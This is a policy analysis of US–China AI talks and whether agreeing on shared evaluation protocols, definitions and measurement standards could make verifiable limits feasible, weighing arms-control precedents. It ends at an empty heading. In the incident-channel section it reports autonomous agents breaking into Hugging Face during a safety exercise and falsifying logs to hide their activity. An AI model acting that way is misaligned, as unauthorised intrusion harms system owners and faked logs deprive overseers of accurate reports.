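# Shared AI evaluation methods as groundwork for verifiable US–China agreements

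## What is proposed and where the US–China talks stand

In September 2026 the United States and China opened an official dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence, which grew out of their trade negotiations. Both governments described its subject as the risks and benefits of AI, and they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the lead American official in the talks, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

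A larger proposal starts from the same point. It holds that if the two countries agree now on how to test AI models, which capabilities count as dangerous and how to measure them, a later agreement with limits and compliance checks becomes feasible. If Washington and Beijing later agreed to bar developers from releasing models above a certain capability, or from training them without certain safeguards, each government would need to know where the line is and whether the other had crossed it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with their 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, which they signed long before they settled how to check it. Among people who take the problem seriously, some want the measuring methods ready before politicians need them, while others doubt that such methods will lead to an agreement until politicians have decided what to limit.

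### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator testing hacking ability might give a model 100 practice computer networks, each with a hidden file, and count how many files it retrieves. The *testing protocol* is the written procedure, which specifies the networks, the tools, the time and money allowed per attempt, the number of attempts, and what counts as success. If the protocol allows ten hours per network instead of one, the same model may well score higher.

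A language model by itself only produces text. To break into a network it needs a *harness*, the software around the model during a test, which runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores notes and supplies instructions. *Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to draw out the model's best performance. Two evaluators could honestly report different results for the same model. One might run it as it came and record 30 files, while the other might spend a month rewriting the instructions and adding a network scanner, and record 60.

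A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. In the hacking example, it could be a 50% success rate, above which a developer must inform its government before release.

Scores contain two kinds of error. *Random error* is the variation between repeated tests, which occurs because the model does not take the same route each time. If a model has an even chance on each of the 100 networks, independently, its score will usually land within about five points of 50. More attempts reduce this error, and with 400 attempts the typical scatter falls to 2.5 percentage points. *Bias* pushes every measurement the same way. If the harness lacks a tool that a real attacker would have, the score comes out too low on every run, and more runs do not correct it. Finding a bias takes *calibration*, a check of the method against cases whose true value both sides know or accept.

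*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, it could mean Chinese testers running the agreed test on an American model and the reverse, or some less intrusive substitute. A *compliance rule* then turns an uncertain measurement into a finding of compliance or breach. Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model whose true success rate exceeds 50%, and the parties declare a breach only when a model retrieves at least 60 files out of 100. A model exactly at the limit would be wrongly found in breach about 3% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 60% would pass nearly half the time. Lowering the threshold to 55 files would cut the second figure to about 13% but raise the first to about 18%. Statistics can quantify this trade-off, but choosing the threshold is a political decision about which mistake is worse.

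"Shared evaluation methods" can mean shared protocols, definitions or measurement standards, and governments could adopt any of these without the others. With shared protocols, a laboratory in Shanghai and one in Maryland would run the hacking test in the same way. Shared definitions would settle what terms such as "autonomous intrusion" or "loss of control" mean before anyone tests for them. Shared measurement standards would set the unit for reporting results, the reference models on which both sides' set-ups must give the same reading, and the margin of error a laboratory must state. With shared protocols alone, two laboratories could run identical tests and still disagree over whether a score of 50 is dangerous.

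How much of this a later agreement would need depends on the kind of agreement. In one kind, a developer whose model passes a threshold must notify someone, add safeguards or hold the model back. Each government could apply such a rule to its own companies and take the other's word that it does the same. That requires common definitions and a test that each side is willing to use at home. In the other kind, which may also contain a threshold, the parties check each other's compliance. That also requires a compliance rule and access to the rival's models, or a substitute for access. Bessent's "best practices" fall short of both kinds, since two governments can exchange practices without adopting any of them.

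### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks went badly. After Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in 2023, their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally suspects that any American initiative to limit a capability is a trap. The newspaper names only American witnesses, and the Chinese participants may remember the meeting differently. In November 2024, in Peru, the two presidents did affirm that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

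The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Sullivan said that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it but that the team showed little interest. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from Asia Society's China centre, puts more weight on staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel, and no institution with technical capacity and authority over advanced models supported it. Both explanations can be true. Two willing presidents can supply the interest that an exchange on testing needs, but their willingness will not be enough if staffing was the problem.

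Interest in talks returned in spring 2026, which the Los Angeles Times attributed to shared alarm over Mythos, a model by the American company Anthropic with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese government announced a new government-to-government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. Asia Society observed at the time that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

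The dialogue began inside the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the designated leads for their countries, held the first session on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, which took place in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit in September. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), and said follow-up would stay within the same trade mechanism. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would next meet, its spokeswoman told him to ask "the competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* The diplomats who led for China in Geneva do not appear to be in charge of this dialogue.

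The summit in Washington turned the session into a standing arrangement. The White House fact sheet provided for a dialogue with its next meeting by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as summarised in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* presents alongside the American one, was similar in substance but called the subject "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither article quotes any wording that mentions testing.

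### The incident channel

The alert channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. It is a small example of an agreement triggered by a threshold, since one side tells the other about incidents above some level of seriousness. Neither government has published that level. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report.

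Two recent incidents make such a channel attractive. In July nearly 700 autonomous agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would probably trigger a notification. He said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would expect the channel to cover incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such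 as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. An intrusion that harms nobody would therefore meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

Some Chinese commentary addresses the same gap. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which cited a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side and proposed an agenda for November. The first item was a shared classification and grading of AI risks that would define what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to severe loss of control. The post argued that later coordination is impossible without a common definition. It also called for rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what follows if it fails to. Like the measurement-first proposal, the post puts definitions first, but it is commentary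 that Beijing has not adopted as a position.

### November and after

Bessent's remark of 10 November is the only official statement on testing so far. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) gave it a slightly different sense by rendering "best practices" as 测试规范, which is closer to "testing norms" or "testing specifications". The Chinese phrase suggests rules to follow rather than methods one may borrow. The difference could be a translator's habit, or it could lead to a misunderstanding about what the two sides are exchanging.

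Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and put little about AI in writing. In its readout, China pledged greater cooperation on AI in general terms. The US had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA pointed out that no written statement after the talks contained this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to decide which operations count as "major".

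On 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The next day he went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

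The next working session was due the same month. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that it was set for 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the session took place, or that either side has given the other a testing protocol, a list of definitions or a set of results. This is only weak evidence that none of it happened, since officials can exchange technical papers without announcing it. The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

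Outside observers have low expectations for the talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a step between dialogue and a treaty. An exchange on pre-release testing would fit into that discussion.

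### Who would do the measuring

Bessent and He are economic officials, so someone else would have to run the tests. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models for the government and is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Asia Society calls it the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it can only make recommendations and cannot license a model or stop a release. Its political support is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluation reports. If CAISI may not publish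 its results at home, it would need explicit permission to explain its methods to Beijing.

The June pause accompanied an executive order that created a second track, in which national security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability and use it to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, again voluntarily. The benchmark is the closest thing the United States has to an official capability threshold, and it is secret because officials worry that a public threshold would reveal too much about American cyber operations. This is awkward for the measurement-first proposal, because the American agencies with the most authority over the question are building the kind of instrument that the United States and China would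 need to share, but in a form they cannot share.

Several of those agencies want the lead. Asia Society expects the National Security Agency, which both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, to insist on a major role. The White House cyber office made its own bid while helping to draft the order, and Trump replaced the head of that office in November. The Energy Department has a separate and longer record. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could aid nuclear or radiological proliferation.

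China has a similar problem. Asia Society lists the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, the state planning commission and the military as bodies with a stake. It also lists technical networks such as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is thus the natural partner for CAISI, but Beijing has given neither it nor any ministry a clear mandate to judge the risks of advanced models. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the people who know how to test a model are mostly not the people who can commit their government.

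The paper suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for a first technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain such abilities and China's own AI safety framework lists the same dangers. Cyber capability, the subject of the American order, would be much harder, given US complaints about Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. The paper predicts that the process will take at least one to two years, involve channels between expert testers under some political oversight, and not end in a single treaty.

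## The case for agreeing on measurement first

The main reason to work on measurement first is the time it takes. If Asia Society is right that a channel between expert testers will take one or two years to build, two governments that start only when they want a treaty will have no agreed way to check it when they need one. Most of the people whose arguments support this view want only an exchange on testing, which would be worth having even if no limits followed. Each supports part of the case, but most don't conclude that shared tests would make limits feasible.

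### Why start before there is a limit

A limit needs a unit of measurement that both sides accept. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes an agreement that lacked one. In 2015, Washington and Beijing promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" giving their own companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, expects similar trouble with AI vocabulary. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. The 2015 case supports limiting things that testers can observe more than it supports technical talks as such, because defining "intent" would not have let either government measure it.

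The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in September 2026 that the two governments define now what would count as a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI, so that the definition could later trigger steps to slow development. Bessent had just ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause. Under this proposal, governments that reject a slowdown today could still work on the definition.

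Some material for shared evaluation methods already exists. Asia Society describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, as the closest thing China has to an official classification of advanced AI risks. The framework grades risks and covers both misuse and loss of control. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also published an AI glossary in instalments, based on unofficial talks they have run for more than five years. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, judged the glossary particularly useful for future negotiations. They also noted that most unofficial dialogues involve foreign policy and military specialists but few technical experts. Such a group can agree on what "autonomous" means, but probably not on how many hours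 a model should get to break into a network in a test.

Methods also take time to mature. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compared AI testing with crash tests for cars and found it far behind. Tests in both countries are new and mostly lack common standards, and a model, unlike a car, changes after release as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Funding is also limited. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, and expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. However, the pace of change weakens the case for an early start, because a protocol that officials write in 2026 may be useless for the models of 2029. More general work, such as rules for stating error, would still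 be useful, as would the people who know how to revise a protocol.

Neither country can calibrate its evaluations alone, because both laboratories have to test the same model before anyone knows whether a score of 50 in Maryland means the same as a score of 50 in Shanghai. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, make the related point that rivals are more likely to trust and use a method for checking compliance if they developed it together. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which provides for unarmed observation flights over its members' territory. Its members agreed in advance to use only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off.

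So far, the only hint that US and Chinese AI evaluations give similar results is one executive's impression of two separate sets of tests. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

Joint work would also give each side someone to talk to. Asia Society argues that cooperation requires institutions on both sides "able to speak the same language", with enough authority to sustain an agreement. CnAISDA does not test models, although several of its members do. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group with real authority, and would welcome that. It also reports that CAISI and other American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. Without such contact, requests are easy to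 misread. For example, Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a system without access to it, and Washington can take this as pressure to hand over American technology.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. RAND concludes that a record of contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. But sharing the design made the United States safer whatever the Soviet Union did with it, and it involved no limits and nothing to verify. The case therefore shows that contact helps rivals cooperate, but not that agreeing on measurement first helps them reach verifiable agreements.

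People who have had such contact are more hopeful than those who have negotiated. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate the chance of progress on twelve possible topics for the talks. The former officials rated only two as better than even: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic on nearly every topic. All thirteen came from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, and people who expect dialogue to work are probably more likely to join a dialogue.

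Finally, arguments about method do less harm before anyone has been accused of a violation. If American testers announced that a Chinese model had crossed a treaty limit before the two sides had discussed the test harness, Beijing would have every reason to blame the harness. Similarly, *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, warns that when trust is low a government may read a technical failure as an attack. Her remedy, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), includes places where experts can disagree and compare methods without political consequences. Before a limit exists, neither government can be sure which method will favour it, although the country with the stronger models can guess that a strict test will catch its own companies first.

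### What rivals can safely work on together

Bucknall and colleagues sorted the risks of working with a rival on AI safety into four types. Their group of 22 researchers includes Singer and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Safety research can advance the world's most capable systems as a side effect. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. Cooperation can also help a rival more than it helps one's own country, which mainly worries the country in the lead. It can expose secrets that aren't about AI, since estimating how well a model would attack a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. It can also let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

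The researchers then weighed these risks in four areas of work. *Verification mechanisms* are technical procedures for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. *Protocols* here include any written procedure or best practice, not only those for testing. *Infrastructure* is shared computing power and software for safety research. *Evaluations* are methods for finding out what a model can do.

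| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a door to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable, if checks cover only claims both sides already know | Possible: inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A backdoor could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal where knowledge is common | Depends on subject and level of detail | No direct access to systems, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
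| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Less likely, since all parties have access | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable: misuse of computing power, tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Real for dangerous abilities | High for cyber-offence, low for bias or false content | Low for shared datasets, higher for joint tests |

They concluded that verification mechanisms and protocols are the less challenging areas, though they did not advise against the other two. Verification is less challenging because it answers a narrow question. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on one named dataset yields a yes or a no, while finding out what data the developer used is open-ended and may reveal anything. To address the backdoor problem, the researchers propose developing the checking tools in public and paying people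 to find flaws.

Protocols work well because they are based on what everybody already knows. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using them to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to specify what should happen when a model passes one. They also suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", which the new alert channel still lacks. They worry most about politics, because governments and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves, and a process that politicians capture may lose its scientific rigour.

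Evaluations of dangerous abilities are harder to share safely because methods for testing an ability can also help develop it. The clearest example is elicitation, or getting a model to show its full abilities. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Sharing such a trick with a rival may help the rival improve its models. A precise test could help someone trying to create a dangerous ability, by showing whether each new version comes closer. Writing good tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities also takes knowledge that governments guard. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger, however, in shared software for running evaluations, or in research on basic problems such as whether a model saw the test questions during training.

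This only partly supports the measurement-first view. The researchers ranked the areas by risk and left the assessment of benefits to others, so the safest area may not be the one a treaty most needs. Protocols are safe where both sides already have the knowledge, but Singer, a co-author, describes testing for extreme risks as new and unsettled. Two governments could therefore write a protocol for familiar tests at little risk, but they would have to develop some of the method together to write one for the abilities they would most want to limit.

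### Sharing the procedure without the test

Even so, the comparison suggests that governments can agree on how to run sensitive tests without sharing the test materials. In the hacking example, both could agree on the hours per attempt, the number of attempts, the types of tools and how to report error, while each kept its practice networks secret.

Singer draws the line in a similar place. He would have the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, but not share either the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A later analysis from his institution, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), suggests as a rule of thumb that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures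 are illustrative, and applying the rule would require measuring both effects.

The separation is imperfect for two reasons. First, the procedure includes elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, which is among the most sensitive things an evaluator knows. If the protocol leaves it out, each side will draw a different amount of ability out of the same model. Second, if each side keeps its test networks secret, the two sides are running different tests, and their scores need not match. Both laboratories could test a model that anyone can download and adjust their scales until the scores agree, but this would establish agreement only around that model's level of ability. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that let a party run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. If these worked for dangerous abilities, they would ease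 the problem of mismatched tests but not the problem of elicitation.

### Chinese support, and an earlier American version

Xiao is the clearest Chinese advocate of such an exchange. In May 2026 she called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology, as small steps that would build familiarity between experts. In September she also proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and saw room to converge on evaluation methods and expectations for pre-release testing. But she does not think technical work is enough. On the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, she finds the obstacles "less technical than political", and she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue.

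AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also reports the views of two other scholars. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would start with the political commitment in the presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, then build on it with detailed frameworks for assessing risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her condition gives Beijing a reason to want early talks, since a country that joins late may find the standard already written. It also means Washington could not simply offer CAISI's procedures for China to adopt.

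The idea predates the current dialogue. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, recommended that the two countries share testing and evaluation standards and procedures. CNAS thought this was politically achievable because testing mostly concerned civilian uses, so officials could talk more candidly. That reason is weaker now that American security agencies are building a secret cyber benchmark. Daniel Castro's argument in ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) has held up better. He argues that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety, including red-team tests, without common laws.

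### What the view takes for granted

The case for measurement first depends on technical agreement having helped past treaties come about. Bucknall and colleagues say the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans and Soviets worked together on checking nuclear tests, helped advance arms control, but the 150-kiloton limit on tests had already been set. The history supports measurement first only if the technical work made governments willing or able to accept a limit they would otherwise have refused.

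It also assumes that testers can measure dangerous abilities well enough. The score has to track the ability that governments fear, with an error that is small compared with the gap between permitted and forbidden models. If a month of elicitation can raise a model's score from 30 files to 60, whether the model meets a limit of 50 depends as much on the tester's work as on what the developer built. Separate laboratories following the same protocol must also get roughly the same answer, or each government will cite its own number.

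Finally, each side must be able to trust results it did not produce, which includes trusting that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses. Without that trust, shared tests could support only rules that each government applies to its own companies.

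## The case that political decisions come first

The measurement-first proposal is based on the assumption that governments hold back from limits partly because they cannot verify compliance. Some writers on arms control suspect that governments mostly hold back because they do not want the limits. On this view, governments will accept imperfect checks if they want an agreement and find fault with any check offered if they do not.

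### Why better measurement may not help

Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", using the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban as an example. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. No scientist had calculated either number, and each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one kind that needed inspectors.

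The hacking test shows how such an argument could run for AI. With the limit at 50% and the breach line at 60 files out of 100, an official who dislikes the limit can complain that too many violators would pass. The testers could respond by making 400 independent attempts and lowering the breach line to 55%. A model exactly at the limit would then fail about 3% of the time, and a model at 60% would pass about 2% of the time instead of nearly half. But the official could then say that the developer may have handed over a weaker model than the one it uses. More attempts wouldn't settle that. Testers would have to look inside the developer's systems, and someone, perhaps in the other capital, would object that they were spying.

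Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage makes a government restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access. Better analysis does not break the loop, because tools that detect a violation can also extract secrets from the same data. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions and politicians choose among those that remain. Measurement still has a role, since a narrower range gives opponents fewer reasonable positions to argue from.

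The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 suggests that good measurement is not enough to produce agreement. The treaty's organisation runs a global monitoring system that can detect even the smallest seismic events, according to the European Leadership Network (2025). Yet the treaty is not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Washington has accused China of nuclear testing. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that a state can call some activities "experiments" rather than "tests", and that accusations become "a tool of leverage" when verification is in dispute. However, the European Leadership Network also credits the treaty with halting most nuclear tests, so an agreed norm with a working monitoring system may restrain governments that refuse to be legally bound.

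Much of the case for settling politics first on AI concerns what Beijing wants. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that the Chinese government treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and say Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Jake Sullivan has similarly said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap, but McGuire served on the National Security Council staff that Sullivan ran, so their accounts are not independent. If they are right, Beijing could see an American offer of a shared test as the first step towards such a trap.

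Washington may be no more willing. Daley points out that a government that expects a lasting lead has little reason to warn its rival about what it is building, though the country behind might welcome a warning.

McGuire considers an effective agreement "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24, and expects Beijing to take limits seriously once it feels outmatched. He cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence. He says US–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the crisis, but nine months after it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. That crisis frightened both governments, however, and his policy is meant to frighten only China's. If China fell further behind, its government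 might decide to negotiate, or it might trust American limits even less.

### When talks take the place of decisions

Technical talks may also let governments avoid political decisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) observed that nuclear-armed states commission studies of verification and discuss them with each other, but resist assigning officials the political questions. It suggested that states are simply more comfortable with technical issues, but that the technical work could still build confidence and produce useful methods.

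Some officials have deliberately used technical talks to hold off an agreement they opposed. In the 1980s the Reagan administration pressed the Soviet Union to accept an on-site method for measuring nuclear explosions. The method required a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb, so it was useless for catching secret tests under a complete ban (van der Vink and Paine, 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government saw this as an advantage, because the more time the two countries spent on irrelevant techniques, the easier it would be "to stave off demands" for a complete ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same that year.

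Paine was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Gaffney's account is stronger evidence because he opposed the ban. An American or Chinese official who wants no limits on AI could likewise welcome years of meetings about test harnesses, especially if the meetings concerned abilities that nobody proposed to limit.

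Van der Vink and Paine add that the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further restrictions on testing. The United States could repeat this arrangement if the National Security Agency, which uses hacking tools, led the evaluation of cyber capability.

### An exchange with no treaty in view

Some people who doubt that a treaty is possible would hold the technical talks anyway, for their own sake. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for Brookings, propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The experts would exchange testing protocols, red-teaming methods and ways of reducing risk, such as techniques for keeping a model inside a safe environment. They would begin with a short list of dangers that both sides can treat as technical problems:

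- help with offensive hacking
- help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- failures of reliability, such as defective code or mistaken advice, that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to restricted American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and Washington itself encourages open models. The experts could still work on making open models more secure.

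MacCarthy and Schonander say the two countries should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms", because they do not want either country's safety measures to depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. By their account, each government had already decided on that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. They think red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue after it has restored some trust. They present McGuire as wanting the dialogue to produce mutual constraints, but he advised Trump to create the conditions for an agreement later.

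Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Since even leading scientists do not know how to keep more powerful models safe, he thinks improving safety in both countries matters more than having them do the same things. The talks would also show each side how well the other understands the risks. American officials could not simply trust a Chinese promise to test for a danger, but a long conversation would show whether their counterparts had thought seriously about it. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win. Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for chips. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough.

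Washington has another reason to attend. Former American officials say the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to disclose less in the talks.

Keeping export controls out of the talks may be difficult. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that his department helped draft the new technology curbs that preceded the Shenzhen summit. Who attends will also matter. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure in Geneva on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political officials, and they want each side to send both this time.

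A modest exchange of this sort could succeed completely without making a treaty easier to verify. If a Shanghai laboratory adapted to its own needs an American idea for testing hackers' tools, Chinese models might become safer, but the two countries' scores would still be impossible to compare.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes going any further than this. The Washington think tank supports talks but warns that they can drift into binding limits, and it wants negotiators to avoid both formal commitments and "verifiable metrics." Like the measurement-first proposal, it assumes that agreed measures make limits more likely. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned after the other signatories had planned their fleets around it, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale. The naval example has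 little to do with measurement, since Japan left openly. The biological example arguably supports better verification, because the convention has never had a standing inspection system.

### How likely a treaty is

Most experts who have commented on the current talks doubt that a treaty is near. Kyle Chan, who called one "very, very unlikely", also told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. VOA reported that McGuire, by contrast, told a panel that the lead is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation.

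War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) finds that the great powers have little interest in new arms control of any kind after the US–Russian nuclear weapons treaty New START expired in February. It classes the AI dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

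These judgements come almost entirely from Americans, and none includes a probability. Experts can also misjudge how soon a government will change its mind. Just before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Within days the two presidents agreed to hold them, though a treaty would be a much larger step.

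### Two replies

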